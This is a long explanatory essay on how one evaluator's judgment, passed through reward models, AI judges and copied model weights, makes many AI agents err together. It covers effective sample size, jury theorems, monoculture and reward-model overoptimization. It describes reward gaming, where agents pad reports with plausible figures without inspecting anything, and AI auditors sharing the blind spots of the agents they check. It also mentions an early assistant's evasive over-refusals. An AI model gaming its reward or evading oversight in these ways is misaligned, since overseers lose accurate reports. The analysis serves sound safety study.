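# Correlated Errors When One Source of Evaluation Steers Many AI Agents

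## How one person's judgment comes to steer many AI agents

Errors are correlated when several decision-makers tend to go wrong on the same cases. Two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook will misdiagnose the same patients, so a second opinion adds little. AI agents can have an unusually pure form of this problem. An agent is an AI system that reads documents, runs software and makes decisions without a person approving each step. Developers train agents to do what an evaluator scores as good work, and a handful of people can be the source of all that scoring. A mistake or loophole in their judgment then reaches every agent.

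Suppose a ruler employs 10,000 inspectors, who visit factories and report whether each one is safe to work in. He replaces them with 10,000 copies of one AI model, which read photographs, camera feeds and company records and write the same kind of report. The ruler is the principal, the person or small group whose judgment the agents ought to serve. He cannot read thousands of reports a day, so an evaluation signal has to stand in for his judgment, both while the agents are in training and once they are at work. An evaluation signal is whatever indicates to agents that their work is good or bad, such as ratings, a written standard, a numerical target or a score from another model.

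### From a judgment to a score

The usual route starts with comparisons, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two reports than to give one of them a score out of 10. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a version of this method, which OpenAI used on GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate and also ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers for some 33,000 prompts. A ranked set of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which can score any answer and so replaces the human judge when another model is trained.

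A reward model sees only which answer won, never why. Write $r(x,y)$ for its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The method assumes that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the judge has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a lead of two points raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Any feature that winning answers tend to have, such as accuracy, politeness or length, can therefore raise the score, even if it was only correlated with the judge's reasons.

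The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its starting point, because a model's score can keep rising after its answers stop improving.

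Ouyang and colleagues chose their forty contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' labels, though the contractors still disagreed with one another on roughly 27% of comparisons. The researchers also wrote the labeling instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and, to save money, had a single contractor judge most comparisons. They acknowledge that the model was learning their own preferences as well as the contractors'. To check whether the result depended on the contractors they had picked, they tested the models with a separate group, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred the new models at about the same rate. That is reassuring about individual quirks but less informative about a standard that everyone had learned from the same source, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how much the instructions themselves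 matter.

A principal can reduce the human part much further by using an AI judge, a language model that grades the work of other models. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, developers can either fit a reward model to the AI judge's preferences or use the judge's scores directly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried the first approach in *Constitutional AI* at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. An assistant produced two answers to each of many provocative prompts, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmfulness, while humans still judged helpfulness. A reward model trained on both sets of judgments then steered the assistant.

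Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants that had learned from human labels alone. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), people are left mostly with deciding on the principles. The ruler could write ten sentences about safe factories and leave the rest to the automated process. A careless sentence among those ten would affect every comparison in which the judge applies it, while a careless label among tens of thousands barely changes a reward model. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that such a small amount of information deserves careful study.

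### From a score to 10,000 copies

Each new human inspector takes years to train, whereas a trained model's weights are a file of numbers that can be copied with little effort. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same file and that the file never changed. Simon Willison reposted the statement on his blog.

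The copies see different factories, and the software usually chooses words partly at random, so their writing varies and some of their mistakes are independent. But they share a disposition. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to think of its replies as "more like policies than individual choices". They also warn that errors can compound or repeat across conversations, which they give as one reason for the model to be cautious about acting on its own initiative.

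A single source can enter at several points along the way, and it matters which, because each leaves something different in common.

Instructions give all the agents the same definition of the job. If the ruler's text omits locked exits from its list of hazards, the inspectors may never look for them. A text can also affect behavior in cases far from those it mentions. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved conduct on tests that looked nothing like that material. Presumably a bad standard can also affect behavior in cases it doesn't mention. Instructions may also come from another copy of the model. Anthropic describes arrangements in which one Claude sends tasks to others as its subagents, and there a misreading by the Claude in charge becomes part of every subagent's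 instructions.

The reward determines which kinds of report the agents commonly favor when their instructions don't specify one. The agents keep these habits after training ends, when no one is scoring them.

Agents that share weights have the most in common, because they share everything else about the model too, including defects that have nothing to do with the ruler's wishes. If the model cannot tell a locked door from a closed one in a dim photograph, no copy can, however well the ruler wrote his ten sentences.

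AI judges can share the blind spots of the models they check. The ruler might assign 500 more copies to audit the inspectors. If those auditors learned from the same reward, they will tend to approve the reports that the reward favored. Developers already use judges this closely related to the models they judge. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI used classifiers based on GPT-4 to decide whether GPT-4's outputs broke a set of human-written rules. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 document, explains that Claude uses the document to rank possible responses and that these rankings can help train future versions. If one version misreads the standard, its rankings could train the next version to misread it too.

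These forms of sharing can occur separately. Ouyang and colleagues trained language models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using only 6-billion-parameter reward models. The language models therefore had different weights but much the same reward. Similarly, a ruler who bought half his inspectors from a second company would avoid some defects of the first company's model, but his own errors of judgment would still affect all the inspectors if both companies trained their models to follow his ten sentences.

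### A mistaken judgment and a gameable signal

Two quite different things can go wrong along this path.

In one case, the principal is mistaken and the agents obey faithfully. The ruler believes that locked factory exits prevent theft and endanger nobody, so when he compares sample reports, he marks down those that raise concerns about the exits. The reward model predicts his choices accurately, the inspectors learn to pass factories with locked exits, and the auditors confirm that the reports are in order. Every part of the system has worked as intended, and the ruler would agree with the score on any single report he was shown.

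In the other case, the principal is right but the signal can be gamed. The ruler knows that people die behind locked exits, and he consistently prefers reports that identify locked exits. In his samples, those reports also happen to be long and full of measurements, because careful people wrote them. The reward model gives credit for length and measurements, so an agent can earn a high score by filling pages with plausible figures without examining any doors. The ruler would reject the report if he visited the factory, but he doesn't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats every reward model as an imperfect proxy, and in its experiments the quality that the proxy stood for first rose during training and then fell.

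A rough test of whether an error comes from the signal or from the principal's own judgment is whether he would agree with the score, by his own standard, if he looked closely and had the facts in front of him. If he would not, the signal is at fault, and better data or a better reward model may repair it. If he would, a more accurate reward model only makes the agents reproduce his error more faithfully, and someone or something has to change his mind to correct it.

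Whether an error comes from mistaken judgment or from a poor signal of that judgment can depend on whose judgment counts. In the work that preceded *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. If the crowdworkers are the principals, the model correctly learned their mistaken judgment. But the developers wanted an assistant that explains its objections, so if they are the principals, the ratings were a poor signal of what they wanted. For later comparisons, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and they say this instruction narrowed the measured difference in harmlessness between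 two of their models.

The two failures can look alike from outside. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare that the company publishes its constitution because people who see a model behave badly cannot always tell whether its trainers intended that or made a mistake. If the conduct contradicts the published text, people can suspect the training, and if it matches, they can suspect those who wrote the text. The ruler's subjects could not make this comparison if he kept his ten sentences secret.

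### The claim about officials

The political claim is that a ruler who replaces officials with AI agents loses a check he needs. The claim has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that one error would affect all 10,000 agents at once, and the second is that human inspectors would have caught it.

The argument that the agents will err simultaneously relies on the mechanism just described, and its strength depends on how much the agents share. Their uniformity also makes them attractive. If the ruler is right about locked exits, all 10,000 copies can be right about them by the next morning, which no human inspectorate could manage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists more consistent implementation of policy among the reasons states will want AI administrators.

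The belief that people would have caught the error is harder to support. Kulveit and colleagues point out that law reaches citizens through the discretion of human officials, and that police and soldiers can question or refuse orders. Askell and colleagues also treat this dependence on willing people as a check on illegitimate power. These arguments are mainly about refusing to do wrong. To catch a mistake, an inspector has to know that locked exits are dangerous, be willing to write so against the ruler's stated view, and get his report past superiors who may prefer to soften it. Ten thousand inspectors who fear for their jobs may approve the locked doors as uniformly as 10,000 AI copies would. The discretion that lets inspectors object also lets dishonest ones take bribes from the factory owner, and Kulveit and colleagues list freedom from corruption, along with freedom from challenges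 to authority, among the attractions of AI systems that a state has successfully brought under control.

Agents also do not have to be obedient. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained in 2022 usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. By contrast, Anthropic now writes that it will sometimes make mistakes and that it wants Claude to challenge it when it does. An inspector model with that disposition might well object to the ruler's view of locked exits. But its readiness to object would come from the same training as the rest of its behavior, so its copies would tend to object to the same orders and overlook the same errors. A ruler who controls the training could also choose not to train the model to object.

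## Why errors from a shared source do not average out

The ruler might guard against bad reports by sending 25 inspectors to the same factory and averaging their estimates of its danger on a 100-point scale. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels. But an error that all the inspectors share stays in the average, no matter how many he sends.

### What an average can remove

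Split inspector $i$'s error into two parts, $e_i = s + u_i$. Here $s$ is the shared error, the same for everyone who looks at that factory, and $u_i$ is the inspector's separate error, which has nothing to do with anyone else's. Let each inspector's error have variance $\sigma^2$, so that $\sigma$ is its typical size, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of that variance that comes from the shared part. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two inspectors' errors. Averaging divides the variance of $N$ separate errors by $N$ but leaves $s$ alone, so the average error has variance

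$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N}+\rho\,\frac{N-1}{N}\right).$$

As $N$ grows, this falls toward $\rho\sigma^2$ and no further. To find how many fully independent inspectors would do equally well, set the variance equal to $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ and solve:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

For any positive $\rho$, this effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to panels of AI judges.

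Suppose a single inspector is typically off by 10 points. The average of 25 independent inspectors is typically off by 2. If the inspectors' errors instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the average is typically off by 4.8, making it about as accurate as the average of 4.3 independent inspectors. Using 10,000 inspectors with the same correlation only reduces the error to 4.5, which is as accurate as just under five independent inspectors.

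Shared errors can reverse a comparison between humans and AI. Suppose an AI inspector is typically off by 3 points and all its copies make the same error. The AI is much more accurate than any one human, but the average of 25 independent humans is typically off by only 2 points, while the average of any number of copies is still off by 3. If the humans' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the copies are again more accurate. What the ruler gives up therefore depends as much on how independent his officials were as on how alike the copies are.

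The variance also doesn't measure constant errors. If the ruler's standard makes every inspector score factories with locked exits 20 points too safe, the estimates may cluster tightly around the wrong number, and adding inspectors will only make them look more precise.

### Ten errors every day, or a thousand on one

If 1,000 agents each handle one case per day with a 1% chance of error, their errors might be independent, or they might all have one cause, such as a badly worded instruction that matters only on certain days.

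| | Independent errors | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Chance of a day with no errors | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 err | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

Most real cases lie between these columns. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the agents' errors raises the standard deviation to about 32, ten times what it would be if the errors were independent.

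The two arrangements also look different to a supervisor. A ruler who tests the independent agents for 100 days will see about 1,000 errors. If he tests the agents with the common cause, he has a 37% chance of seeing none. His 100,000 perfect reports would then amount to only 100 trials of the common cause.

A shared error can be harder to find by comparing reports but easier to find by visiting a factory. When the bad day comes, no report stands out from the others, but a visit to any one factory would reveal the mistake. Under the independent arrangement, a visit to one factory on an ordinary day has only a 1% chance of finding an error.

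### Unanimity and majorities

Agreement among the inspectors is less reassuring when their errors share a source. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are $(0.7/0.3)^9$, or about 2,050 to 1. Those odds do not hold if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose instead that in one case out of five, all nine rely on the same photograph and give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. In the other cases they judge independently. The correlation is only 0.2, but a unanimous verdict is now right 74% of the time. Nine independent judges rarely agree completely, so most of the unanimous verdicts come from the cases with the shared photograph. With 1,000 judges, practically all unanimous verdicts would come from those cases, and they would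 be no more reliable than one judge's opinion. Kohli tested nine AI models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy.

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is greater than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. At $p=0.6$, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If $p$ is below one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

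The theorem needs independence because it relies on the share of correct votes settling close to $p$. That share has the same kind of variance as the average error above, so a positive correlation stops it from settling. Suppose each inspector is right 70% of the time about ordinary factories but only 20% of the time about factories with locked exits, which make up a fifth of all factories. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so Condorcet's condition seems to hold. But a very large majority will be right about nearly every ordinary factory and wrong about nearly every one with locked exits, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. For factories with locked exits, one inspector chosen at random would be right more often than the majority.

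The ruler also cannot simply demand judges who are both expert and independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. Good evidence and training make people competent, but people often get both from the same places, which makes their judgments less independent. Other versions of the theorem are less hopeful than Condorcet's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the best group is fairly small in some versions, and even enormous groups remain fallible in others.

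### When a better tool lowers the total

So far, the shared source has done harm by being wrong on a particular day or about a particular kind of factory. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm without any such failure, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each user had before.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true values, so each relies on a noisy ranking. A firm can use its own human evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

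The problem arises when the second firm hires. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it usually gets that evaluator's first choice, which may be a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this choice to that of a committee that has filled one post and must fill another. The committee can take the next name on its list, or meet again the next day and make a new ranking of the remaining candidates.

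Their result needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. A firm hiring second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates to choose from.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own evaluator, because that gives it an independent assessment. As the algorithm improves, the firm reaches a point where it does equally well with either. But it would do better with a human evaluator if its rival also used one, so if both firms use the algorithm, both would gain by switching to human evaluators together. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other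 does, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

The effect can be small. In one example with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of noisy ranking, sharing has no effect, and if the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small, steady loss may be hard to notice.

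Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if each firm chooses its advice in its own interest, total welfare is at least half of the best that any combination of choices could achieve, regardless of the number of firms and sources of advice. They find this reassuring, and it does mean that the proportional loss can't keep growing as more firms join. But the guarantee requires non-negative candidate values and rankings that are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

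Without that last condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues construct an admittedly unrealistic case in which a shared algorithm always ranks the star candidate first and worthless candidates just below. With ten firms, the first hires the star, worth 10, and the other nine hire candidates worth nothing, whereas independent evaluators would have found candidates worth about 55 in total. For milder violations, they prove bounds on the loss that worsen gradually. A ruler who sincerely believes locked exits are harmless violates the condition in the same way, because his standard will reliably rank some dangerous factories above safe ones.

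Neither result applies directly to his inspectorate, because his inspectors don't compete for factories. The models also assume that human evaluators err independently, but officials who fear the same superior may not. A second evaluation that doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes is still valuable there. An office that replaces its evaluators one by one with something better can lose that benefit even if each replacement is reasonable.

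### How much agreement is too much

All of this assumes $\rho$ is known. In practice, someone has to estimate it from records of which models got which questions wrong, which is awkward. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guesses among the wrong answers. It is unclear whether 60% is excessive, because some wrong answers may be more tempting than others.

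Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) press this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Any claim of excess agreement needs a baseline, a model of how often independent systems would agree. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two systems are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Someone who knows only that each system is right 70% of the time would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure is about 70%, even if the two systems are unrelated.

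Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two public leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time with a baseline that accounted for each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. In another experiment, Jo and colleagues used 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they analyzed only the 40 built by one method, called a random forest, the errors seemed uncorrelated. The analysis inferred each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every random forest got wrong counted as hard. When the researchers added other kinds of models, which got some of those questions right, they could see the correlation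 among the random forests. Mistakes shared by copies of a single model would therefore be hardest to detect if only those copies were compared.

Some findings hold up despite the objection. On the larger leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that neither overall accuracy nor subject specialty explained well. The groups better matched the models' origins, such as common contributors and model families, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. They leave the question open for the other leaderboard, where the models may be too similar for shared traits to be detected. Kohli partly avoids the circularity by measuring difficulty from disagreement among 100 people per question. In his main dataset, this measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved,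 though questions that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for models.

The choice of baseline affects the ruler's remedy more than the danger he faces. If every copy misjudges dim photographs, the factories in them go uninspected whether we call this monoculture or blame the difficulty of the photographs. But if dim photographs are hard for everyone, a second company's model won't help, and the ruler needs better cameras.

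### Getting independence back

If AI agents share too much, can their operator make them fail separately without collecting all the data anew? *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a version of this question for programs that learn yes-or-no judgments from labeled examples, examining how often $k$ programs will all be wrong about the same case. If one program errs on a case with probability $q$, then $k$ programs trained on entirely separate datasets all err with probability $q^k$. With $q=0.1$ and five programs, that is 1 in 100,000. For five copies of one program, the probability is still 1 in 10.

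Whether a single dataset can do nearly as well depends on where the errors come from. Sometimes the dataset lacks the relevant examples. If it contains no factory with locked exits, retraining on it will not reveal what such factories look like. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to $\gamma$ requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to $\log(1/\gamma)$. For example, if a normal dataset contains on average one factory of some rare kind, the ruler needs about 4.6 times as much data to get the chance of missing that kind entirely below 1%, and about 6.9 times as much to get it below 0.1%.

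Other errors come from chance inside the training process, such as the random numbers with which it starts. Here retraining on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues consider a learning method with an unusual kind of stability: if one keeps the random numbers and replaces the dataset with another from the same source, its judgment of any given case changes with probability at most $\eta$. Such a method's errors depend mostly on the random numbers, so new random numbers give it a real second chance. Provided that $q$ is below one half, the probability that $k$ retrained programs all fail is at most

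$$(2q+\sqrt{\eta})^k$$

for at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{\eta}$ of possible datasets. With $q=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$ and five programs, the bound is about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Methods this stable need a great deal of data, however, and Cohen and colleagues say that splitting a larger dataset among the programs is usually more practical.

The original problem returns if the inspectors share an underlying model. Suppose one general-purpose model in ten has a blind spot for locked exits, and any inspector built from such a model always misses them. Five inspectors built from five separate models would all miss them once in 100,000 times. If all five were built from the same model, they would all miss them one time in ten, even if the ruler did the rest of their training independently.

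The theorems also assume that the labels are correct. They cover gaps in the ruler's data and accidents of training, but not his mistaken belief about locked exits. If he labels every new dataset himself, each will contain the same mistake, however many he collects. To avoid repeating it, he needs labels from someone who doesn't share his belief, or evidence from actual fires.

### When it does no harm for errors to coincide

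Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, so it matters only if the total damage depends on how many errors happen at once. If each error by one of the 1,000 agents costs the ruler a $100 refund, he pays $1,000 a day on average whether the errors are independent or correlated. As long as he can afford an occasional bill of $100,000, he has little reason to prefer either.

Often the damage grows faster than the number of errors. A city can absorb the wrongful closure of ten factories, because the workers can look for jobs at the others, but not the closure of all 1,000. If damage rises with the square of the number of errors, errors with a common cause do about 90 times as much damage on average as independent errors. Correlation is therefore dangerous when the ruler relies on some agents being right while others are wrong. It can be useful, though, when a single failure is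 enough to ruin everything. If any one agent's mistake would leak a secret, 1,000 independent agents will almost certainly leak it on the first day, while agents that all fail together have a 99% chance of keeping it that day.

A shared error also keeps producing wrong reports until someone notices it. If the agents file complaints in the wrong folder, a clerk will probably notice within a day, and one change to the common instructions can correct all the agents. But if the agents approve locked exits, the error may go unnoticed until a factory burns, and correcting the instructions then won't help the people who were inside.

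## What happens when a model is optimized against one imperfect evaluator

So far the inspectors have made errors only by accident. Training, however, searches for the reports that score highest, including some that the evaluator misjudges. A flaw that affects one ordinary report in a thousand can end up in most of the reports a trained model writes. An evaluator who agrees with the ruler about nearly every report he has seen can still become a bad guide once a model is trained against his scores.

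### A model in place of the ruler

To measure this effect, researchers need both the proxy score (the evaluator's score) and the true quality of a very large number of answers, and having people judge them all is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from Ouyang and colleagues. The experiment treated its scores as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models against the proxies and used the gold model only to track true quality.

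They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model doesn't change, so $n$ measures the amount of search. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model.

One question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored highest a description of a tornado as swirling air full of sharp debris. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34, on a scale where the unoptimized model averages zero. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve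 in which true quality first rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues call the harmful part of this process overoptimization.

### The two curves

To draw the curve, they needed a measure of how much optimization had taken place. They used the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a model's behavior has moved from its starting point. Take an answer from the optimized model, work out how many times likelier that model is to give it than the original model was, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the optimized model's answers:

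$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}.$$

Suppose an inspector model passes half of all factories before training and 90% afterward. If we look only at its verdicts, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if training had changed nothing, and 0.69 if the model now passed every factory.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives 1.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.

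Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. If $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, they found that

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement stops. Both depend on the proxy, and the values for one method don't apply to the other. The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit. The second is probably wrong for very small $d$, but the first, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

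Some made-up coefficients show the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve. Let $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, and let the proxy score rise by 1.2 for each unit of $d$. (In the experiments, the proxy score rose in roughly a straight line.)

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | $d$ | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
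| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

True quality peaks near $n=147$ answers. By 60,000, a third of the gain is lost, and by about 24 million, all of it would be. Someone watching only the proxy score would see steady progress throughout. Stopping too early loses little quality by comparison, since the answer the proxy picks from 10 is better than the one it picks from 60,000.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-$n$ curve does so at twice the distance of its peak. However, comparing the methods by distance is unfair because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

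### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once people rely on it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Goodhart's law now usually reads "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

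The regressional effect comes from ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Suppose an answer's score is its quality $Q$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves centered on zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

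$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid Q+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, an answer that scores 5 has an expected quality of 4, and an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 8. These scores overstate quality, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. As Gao and colleagues note, this kind of noise can make true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score but can never make it fall.

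Independent noise can make true quality fall as selection gets stronger if the noise is occasionally enormous. Suppose a glitch gives one report in 10,000 a huge random bonus. If the ruler picks the highest-scoring of 10 reports, he will almost certainly avoid the glitch and get a good one. If he picks from 100,000, the winner will almost certainly be a glitched report, little better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for quality and error that are independent. If extreme errors are rare enough, selecting for ever higher scores raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If they are common enough, true quality falls back to where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that the highest scores can correspond to lower quality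 when the errors have a thicker tail than quality does.

Even then, picking the highest-scoring reports can't lower quality below its starting level, because a good report never needs a larger error in its favor than a bad one to reach the same score. The formulas of Gao and colleagues do fall below that level when $d$ is large enough, so independent noise alone can't explain them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two public reward models and found little sign of extreme scores, though they suspect that real errors depend on quality.

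The extremal effect is the more likely cause. A relationship that holds over the usual range can fail outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so anyone who relies on it will underestimate the worst storms. Similarly, longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. The language model then writes answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and therefore most of the $\beta$ term, to this effect. They interpret the difference between the early slopes (1.2 for the proxy score and 1 for true quality in the example above) as regressional.

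Causal effects arise because changing a measure may not change what it correlates with. For example, when the ruler rewards measurements, he gets more measurements but not more careful inspectors. In the experiments, this would look much like noise, because the score would rise without quality improving.

In the adversarial case, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Soviet managers had similar opportunities to exploit production targets. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator on purpose, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so applying the formulas to newer models requires caution.

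### Better evaluators and better agents

In the 2022 experiments, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as proxy size increased, so true quality peaked later and higher. In the made-up example, halving $\beta$ would double the peak's height to 2.0 and move it from 147 answers to about 24 million.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many helped substantially. A ruler who has judged only a few hundred pairs of reports therefore can't make up for the shortage by training on them repeatedly.

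A better agent doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. One might have expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. They tested only two sizes, but if the result holds more widely, buying a better inspector model would neither widen the ruler's gap nor close it.

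Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point, as Ouyang and colleagues had done, didn't help much either. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved along the curve but didn't raise the curve, although the researchers suspect that this depends on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues show that a penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. A model can then raise its average proxy score without limit while hardly moving from its starting point, by very occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score.

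### The same curve in newer methods

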